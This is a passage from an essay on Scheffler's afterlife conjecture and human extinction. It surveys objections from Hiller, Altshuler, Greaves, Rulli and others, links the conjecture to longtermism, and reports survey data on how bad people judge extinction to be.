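| The missing case | Apples only: not given | Present people live on indefinitely, with no new generations: not given |

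The oranges may look ten times as valuable as the apples, but only because the traveller loses them second. Losing the apples first removes 10 units of value, and then losing the oranges removes 100. Apples alone would also keep the traveller alive, and could also be worth 100. If the traveller lost the oranges first, that would remove 10 units, and losing the apples would then remove 100.

The human case has the same structure. Ending our indefinite survival lowers the value by 1,000, and then ending the supply of new generations lowers it by another 9,900. If the two goods simply added up, the missing case, in which we survive indefinitely but no new generations arrive, would be worth 1,100. But it could be worth 10,500, more than the actual world, without changing any of the values that Scheffler's argument relies on, because his premises don't cover this case.

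One might object that fruit is only a means to survival, so one kind can replace another, whereas people are valuable in themselves. Hiller answers that future people are, if anything, more replaceable. We would not mourn if a different but equally happy set of people came to exist, but nobody can replace the particular people we love.

This doesn't quite answer the objection, because the question is whether long-lived contemporaries could replace successors. It seems they could for many of our projects. A cancer researcher whose contemporaries lived indefinitely would have patients to cure, and a novelist would have readers.

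Scheffler comes close to granting this himself. When he discusses people who expect a personal afterlife, he allows that living a value-laden life may require confidence in either one's own survival or humanity's. He thinks this fits his view, because it is still remarkable that people who expect no personal afterlife should find humanity's extinction more threatening than their own death. But if either kind of survival is enough, then needing one when we lack the other doesn't show that it matters more to us.

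Hiller proposes two choices to test the ranking. In the first, we have long known that humanity is dying out, and a benevolent deity offers either to send new generations or to let the present one live on indefinitely. In the second, we already have both, and a malevolent deity makes us give one up. Hiller suspects that most people would choose the present generation each time, but he calls this armchair conjecture. He notes that economists find people heavily discount benefits to later generations, while psychologists have found that concern for them often grows with age. Neither finding settles the matter, since everyday choices may not reveal people's deeper values.

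He also questions whether we are as calm about death as Scheffler says. Scheffler excludes believers in a personal afterlife from "we" from the start, and they may be the very people who would find permanent death catastrophic.

The afterlife conjecture survives all this, as does a conditional form of the claim about dependence. Given that we are going to die, the end of humanity would damage our confidence in our activities more than the prospect of our own death does. This conditional claim matters in practice because indefinite life is not an option. It does not follow that we would choose humanity's survival over our own if we could have only one.

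Hiller doubts even a more modest claim about the limits of our egoism, since we may care about others only because our own lives are so short. But our short lives would then explain where this concern comes from without showing that it is selfish.

### Mortality and what we value

In the book's third lecture, *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler gives a reason to rate the missing case low. He accepts, against the ancient philosophers Epicurus and Lucretius, that it is reasonable to fear death. But according to the lecture's abstract, he also argues that without death we could not stay confident that our activities are valuable.

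Scheffler's argument begins from the idea that a life has a beginning, a middle and an end. The Notre Dame review quotes his view that love, work, achievement and humour count as values for us because of their role in lives of limited length. He is partly following Bernard Williams, who argued that an immortal person would eventually run out of desires that gave them a reason to live. *Reconstructing Scheffler's Afterlife* quotes his conclusion that our confidence in our values requires "that we should die and that others should live". Scheffler finds this conclusion "strange and unsettling".

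This gives Scheffler some reply to Hiller, but it also makes the comparative claim less surprising. If living for ever would spoil what we value, a preference for humanity's survival might show only that immortality is not worth having. Hiller says much the same about people who would choose future generations because they expect endless life to be tedious. He also points out that living for an indefinitely long time is not the same as living for ever.

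In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler argues that the third lecture shows less than Scheffler supposes. He accepts that our projects might collapse if we became immortal, but he thinks this shows only that they are projects for mortals. Immortals might have their own projects, such as documenting the extinction of every star, and those projects would collapse if the immortals learned that they were going to die.

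This undermines the original comparison. The proper match for suddenly learning that humanity will end would be immortals suddenly learning that they are mortal, and we have no idea how well their projects would survive the news. We know only that people who chose their projects as mortals can carry on with them. According to Altshuler, we work for later generations because one lifetime is too short for much of what we want to do. The collective afterlife matters to us because we have adapted to the fact that we will die, so we cannot say that it matters more than our own survival, which we have had to give up.

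Altshuler goes further and argues that concern for the collective afterlife is largely a concern for personal survival. People want to leave something of themselves behind, such as children, books or other people's memories of them. These traces have to express who the person was, so nail clippings would not count. Altshuler draws on Derek Parfit, who thought that survival consists in connections between experiences, and that some of these continue after death when other people remember us or act on our advice. On this view, we partly survive through our traces, but only while there are people for them to influence. Even if Parfit was wrong about survival, the wish to survive in this way could still explain why we want humanity to go on.

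The explanation fits novelists and founders of institutions better than it fits the cancer researcher, who may not care whether anyone remembers her so long as somebody finds a cure. It also doesn't fit anyone who prefers Kauppinen's unconnected civilisation to extinction, since that civilisation would preserve no trace of them. Altshuler allows that we may have other reasons to value the collective afterlife, and claims only that the desire for personal survival plays a significant part.

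## What the conjecture adds to the case against human extinction

Everyone now alive will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, and many will die painfully and too soon. If humanity survives, though, other people will outlive them. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen asks why that should matter so much.

A common argument against human extinction is that it would prevent an enormous number of good lives. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out this reasoning in her review of Scheffler's later book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* She gives ten million billion as a fairly conservative estimate of the number of future people. Raising the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001% would then mean a billion fewer lives in expectation, which she considers roughly as bad as killing a tenth of the population.

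This answer assumes that it is good to add happy people to the world. In a paper announced on the Queen's University website, Owen Clifton notes that many philosophers object that we have reason to make people happy but not to create more happy people. Clifton adds that a large enough dystopia could contain more happiness than a utopia, yet losing the dystopia would not seem terrible.

Scheffler's conjecture points to a different loss, one that falls on people who already exist and value things. In a footnote to his lectures, Scheffler mentions the view that human existence has so much impersonal value that any future with people is better than any future without them. He finds this implausible and wants to explain differently why humanity's survival matters to us. That is a narrower aim than explaining why extinction would be bad, so using the conjecture to argue against extinction takes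 some extra steps.

### The argument from present valuing

1. People's lives are value-laden largely because of the activities and relationships they value.
2. Many of these activities depend on humanity surviving long after the people who engage in them are dead.
3. So if humanity ended soon, people would lose much of what makes their lives value-laden.
4. It is bad for people to lose this.

The conclusion is that human extinction in the near future would be bad for people now alive, even if it shortened nobody's life and there is no reason to create happy people. But "depend" in the second premise could mean attitudinal or evaluative dependence, and its meaning determines which cases the argument covers.

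Suppose everyone learns that humanity will end in a hundred years. If attitudinal dependence is true, many people will lose heart and live worse lives as a result. If evaluative dependence is also true, they will be at least partly right to lose heart. A century is long enough for a cancer cure to help many patients, so the loss of value would probably be small at first and grow as the date approached.

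Suppose everyone dies tonight, painlessly and without warning. The deaths would be terrible, but attitudinal dependence gives no further reason to think the extinction bad, because nobody would have time to lose confidence in the value of what they do. Evaluative dependence does give a further reason, because it implies that a researcher's last twenty years of work would have been worth much less than she thought, even though she would never find out.

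If attitudinal dependence were the whole argument, the only harm would be the loss of confidence, and a government that knew about an unstoppable asteroid could remove that harm completely by keeping it secret. Hardly anyone would think that secrecy made the extinction all right. The argument therefore also needs evaluative dependence, the claim that Wolf, Timmerman and Johnston give us most reason to doubt.

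### Does it matter when humanity ends?

The argument gives little reason to oppose extinction in a million years, at least from our point of view, because an end that distant would hardly affect the value of what we do now. The people alive shortly before the end would suffer the loss instead.

One problem for this argument is that humanity will end at some time, so some generations will have to live near the end. If the loss falls only on them, postponing extinction mostly moves the loss from one group of people to another. The total loss would be about the same whether extinction came in a hundred years or a million, provided that the last generations were of similar size. By contrast, if extinction is bad because it prevents good lives, every extra century of good lives makes things better.

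In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) accepts that the timing of extinction makes no difference from an impersonal perspective. But he thinks each generation has its own reasons to prefer that it happen later. Some generation has to be last, and each can reasonably hope to avoid being the one. Other considerations can outweigh these reasons, since Lenman thinks it is wrong to bring many people into the world knowing that they will suffer, even to prolong humanity.

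The conjecture fits this position well because it describes what a generation near the end would lose, but it doesn't give anyone an impersonal reason to delay extinction. Such a reason might come from a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, developed in *Unfinished Business*, that extinction any time soon would leave important human business unfinished. If humanity could finish some of this business given enough time, a later end would be better than an earlier one.

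### Why Worry About Future Generations?

Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, relies less on the conjecture. He objects to the common assumption that concern for future people is mainly a duty of beneficence, a moral duty to promote well-being. According to Greaves, he objects because people who assume this treat every reason to care as a matter of moral duty and generally take the motive to be sympathy.

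Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, identify two further disagreements. Scheffler rejects temporal neutrality because we are attached to things we value now but not to things that merely could exist, however valuable they would be. He also denies that we need a population axiology, which ranks possible populations from better to worse, to have reasons to care about humanity's future.

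Scheffler offers four kinds of attachment-based reasons instead. Reasons of interest arise because we live better lives when our activities contribute to something that will outlast us. Medical research is one example, and philosophy is another, since few philosophers want to spend their lives writing only for themselves. Reasons of love come from an attachment to humanity itself. Someone who loves humanity will be distressed at the thought of its destruction, much as they would be if a person they loved were in danger.

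Reasons of valuation concern everything else we value that would disappear with us, such as beautiful singing, hilarious jokes and family celebrations. Reasons of reciprocity arise because later generations depend on us for the conditions they live in, and we depend on them for the value of our activities and our peace of mind. Greaves compares this to two people scratching each other's backs. Meijers and Wolters find it unclear how this mutual dependence produces a non-moral reason.

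Only the reasons of interest and reciprocity depend heavily on the conjecture. Someone who thinks that singing would be just as valuable in an infertile world can still love humanity and want people to go on singing. The 2018 position is therefore much harder to refute than the argument from present valuing, but it also relies less on the conjecture.

Rulli's *On value dependence and meliorative projects* (2021) challenges the reasons of interest. She asks why humanity should be different from a person about to die, who can still find much of value in the time they have left. The comparison has a weakness, because the last generation can't count on others to carry on what it cared about, as a dying person usually can.

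Her other objection seems to me more damaging. Meliorative projects, which aim to make life better for future people, are valuable if those people exist, but Rulli argues that this value is no reason for them to exist. A fire brigade is valuable because there are fires, but this gives nobody a reason to want more fires. Similarly, we want a cure for cancer because people will get cancer, and it would be strange to want more people so that the cure could help them. This removes cancer research, Scheffler's main example, from the case for continuing humanity. It leaves projects such as writing novels or keeping up a tradition, where people may want successors to share in something good.

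### How far is this from utilitarianism?

Greaves thinks Scheffler has "oversold" how much his account differs from a broadly utilitarian one. If reasons of interest are self-interested, she finds it grotesque to give them much weight, because the happiness of a vast number of people is at stake and we would be protecting it partly to feel better about our own lives while cycling to work or hanging out the laundry.

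Scheffler rejects this reading. He says we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves replies that the reasons of interest then add nothing new. These reasons reduce to reasons of love and valuation if the basic fact is that future people matter to us, and to the utilitarian account if it is that future people simply matter.

She also doubts that love and valuation answer the original question. Telling people that humanity's end would distress them is close to telling them that they care about humanity's survival, and they may still wonder why they should. She responds to the complaints about duty and sympathy by pointing out that utilitarianism is basically a view about which outcomes are better. Some utilitarians do without the idea of obligation, and most have recognised motives other than sympathy.

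Greaves is right about the reasons of interest, but I think she underestimates how much love of humanity can differ from utilitarianism in what it recommends. Suppose we could let another species replace us, and its members would be more numerous and somewhat happier. A utilitarian should welcome this, but someone who loves humanity need not. They can also disagree about population size. Meijers and Wolters argue that Scheffler, despite his dislike of axiology, does rank outcomes, because he has to regard a world where humanity flourishes as better than one where it doesn't. But this ranking may not depend on how many people there are, which no utilitarian who adds up happiness could accept.

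Meijers and Wolters worry instead that non-moral reasons are easily outweighed. Rich people may have non-moral reasons to end global poverty, but those are trivial compared with how bad and wrong poverty is. Meijers and Wolters suggest a way to strengthen Scheffler's reasons. If justice requires us to protect people's ability to live by their own idea of a good life, and they need humanity to continue to do so, we owe it to our contemporaries to look after future generations. This would be a real duty, though not one owed to future people, and it would again depend on the conjecture.

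Scheffler's more recent work extends his position without changing it much. *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* stresses that humanity will survive only if enough people have a strong and stable motive to solve the problems that threaten it. *One Life to Lead* (Scheffler 2025) defends an "attachment-sensitive" account of what it is to lead a life. According to Thomas Nagel's review in the *London Review of Books*, the book again rejects temporal neutrality and impartial maximising, and returns to the love of humanity. It also argues that the claims of our attachments are an integral part of morality, within limits set by fairness and justice. If these attachments include our attachment to humanity, Scheffler has a better answer to the charge that his reasons are trivial because they are not moral.

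### What has to survive?

In the philosophy journal Inquiry, R. Jay Wallace argues that the humanity we love is a species that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings over its history, not just a biological species. Caring about humanity in this sense gives us reason to care about future generations, but Wallace thinks it gives us no reason to be directly concerned about the fate of individual future people.

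That is a serious limitation. Wallace himself says that social conditions that met everyone's basic needs might be bad for great cultural achievements. If so, someone moved only by love of humanity in his sense might have a reason to prefer the hungrier and more cultured society. We seem to need beneficence here, and Scheffler does allow it a role in our thinking about future generations.

Johann Frick also has more than biology in mind when he writes about the value of humanity. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is to respond properly to humanity's final value, meaning its value for its own sake. The second reason appeals to anyone who accepts the intuition of neutrality, which is that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Frick also discusses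 John Broome's "greediness objection" to this intuition. Roughly, the objection is that if adding people is neutral, it can cancel out real harms, so that a change that hurts existing people but adds new ones no longer counts as worse.

Final value covers cases that are difficult for the argument from present valuing. It would make sudden extinction bad whether or not anyone's projects depended on the future, and it could give reasons to people who feel no attachment to humanity. But those people may well deny that humanity has final value.

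Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that whether and how we should prevent extinction often depends on what we mean by humanity, which in turn depends on what we value about humans. Scheffler raises the issue in a long footnote to his lectures, where he imagines that human beings are about to disappear but a new species of nonhuman persons will suddenly emerge on earth. If this restored our confidence in our activities, perhaps we need only that persons of some kind live on after us. Or perhaps we need successors who share our values and keep up our traditions, in which case nonhuman persons with our values might do just as well, and human beings without those values would be no help.

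Scheffler thinks we hope later generations will share our most important values, but that human survival also matters to us apart from that hope. We want humanity to go on even though its values will change in ways we can't predict and wouldn't always welcome. A new species that replaced us might be some consolation, depending on what it was like and how its history related to ours. He doubts we would find it as good as human survival, partly because it would not give us a personalised relation to the future.

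This is plausible as psychology, but the value of our activities seems to depend less on species. A mathematical proof would be useful to anyone who could follow it, though a cure for human cancers would be useless to creatures that didn't get them. Danaher requires only that our successors share some of our values, aspirations and needs and do not live in misery. Wallace worries about more gradual change. Biological limits shape most of our achievements in art, science and sport, and he thinks similar activities might seem to have lost their value if genetic enhancement altered those limits too drastically.

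### The long-term future

Hiller thinks that Scheffler's argument, if sound, would give people a strong motive to deal with climate change and would support at least a limited form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many people are unmoved by the happiness of strangers who may never exist, but they care about their work, their traditions and their children. If these depend on humanity's future, people have a reason to protect it without first settling population ethics.

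This support is limited. Longtermists usually base their most striking conclusions on the number of future people, which the conjecture doesn't use. Suppose, generously, that extinction in the near future would take all the value out of the lives of the eight billion people now alive. Reducing its probability by 0.00001% would then be worth the equivalent of 800 lives, compared with a billion on Greaves's estimate. That is still worth a lot, but it would not justify neglecting present needs to reduce the risk by tiny amounts. The conjecture would also give us less reason to prevent extinction beyond Kauppinen's meaning horizon, although most of the people longtermists want to protect would live after that.

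Even the motivational benefit is uncertain. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) presents an economic model in which people who acknowledge a higher risk of extinction become more impatient and so have less incentive to invest in preventing it. People can offset the risk of their own death by having children, but they have no way to offset the risk that everyone dies. With a stable population and a 1% annual risk of extinction, they would value a benefit a century away at little more than a third of its full worth. The model is about consumption, not meaning, but the conjecture suggests a similar danger, since people who have lost heart may make little effort to prevent extinction.

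### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public how bad extinction would be. Given a choice between "bad" and "not bad", 78% of the 183 Americans in the first study called it bad. The main experiments used a comparison devised by Derek Parfit to test whether people thought extinction uniquely bad. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the latter meant that they found extinction uniquely bad.

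The researchers varied the description in five ways, with 1,251 British and 855 American participants. The percentages include only participants who gave the expected ranking.

| Condition | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe sterilises 80% or 100% of people | 47% | 29% |
| As in the first, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
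| As in the first, but survival leads to a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The sterilisation condition is close to Scheffler's infertility scenario, because humanity ends without the catastrophe killing anyone. In this condition, the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad doubled, from 50 of 213 to 97 of 208. The increase among American participants narrowly missed statistical significance. In both countries, most people still thought that the difference between nobody and 80% of people being sterilised was bigger than the difference between 80% and everyone.

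This result seems to count against Scheffler. If a fifth of humanity stayed fertile, there would still be patients, readers and heirs to our traditions, so the step from 80% to 100% is the one that should threaten our activities. But sterilizing 80% would also leave billions of people unable to have children, and participants may have given this more weight. Their answers also changed greatly when the researchers reminded them of the long term, which suggests that many had not thought about it. Among 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause, 86% of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad even in the first condition.

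These experiments measured how bad people judged extinction to be and did not test the afterlife conjecture. Someone could rank extinction as only slightly worse than the alternative and still be unable to continue writing their novel after learning that extinction was coming. A direct test would ask people to imagine the infertility scenario and rate how worthwhile each of their own activities seemed, how much reason they had to continue it and how much they still cared about it. A second group would answer the same questions about a world in which only 80% of people were sterile. No published experiment seems to have done this.
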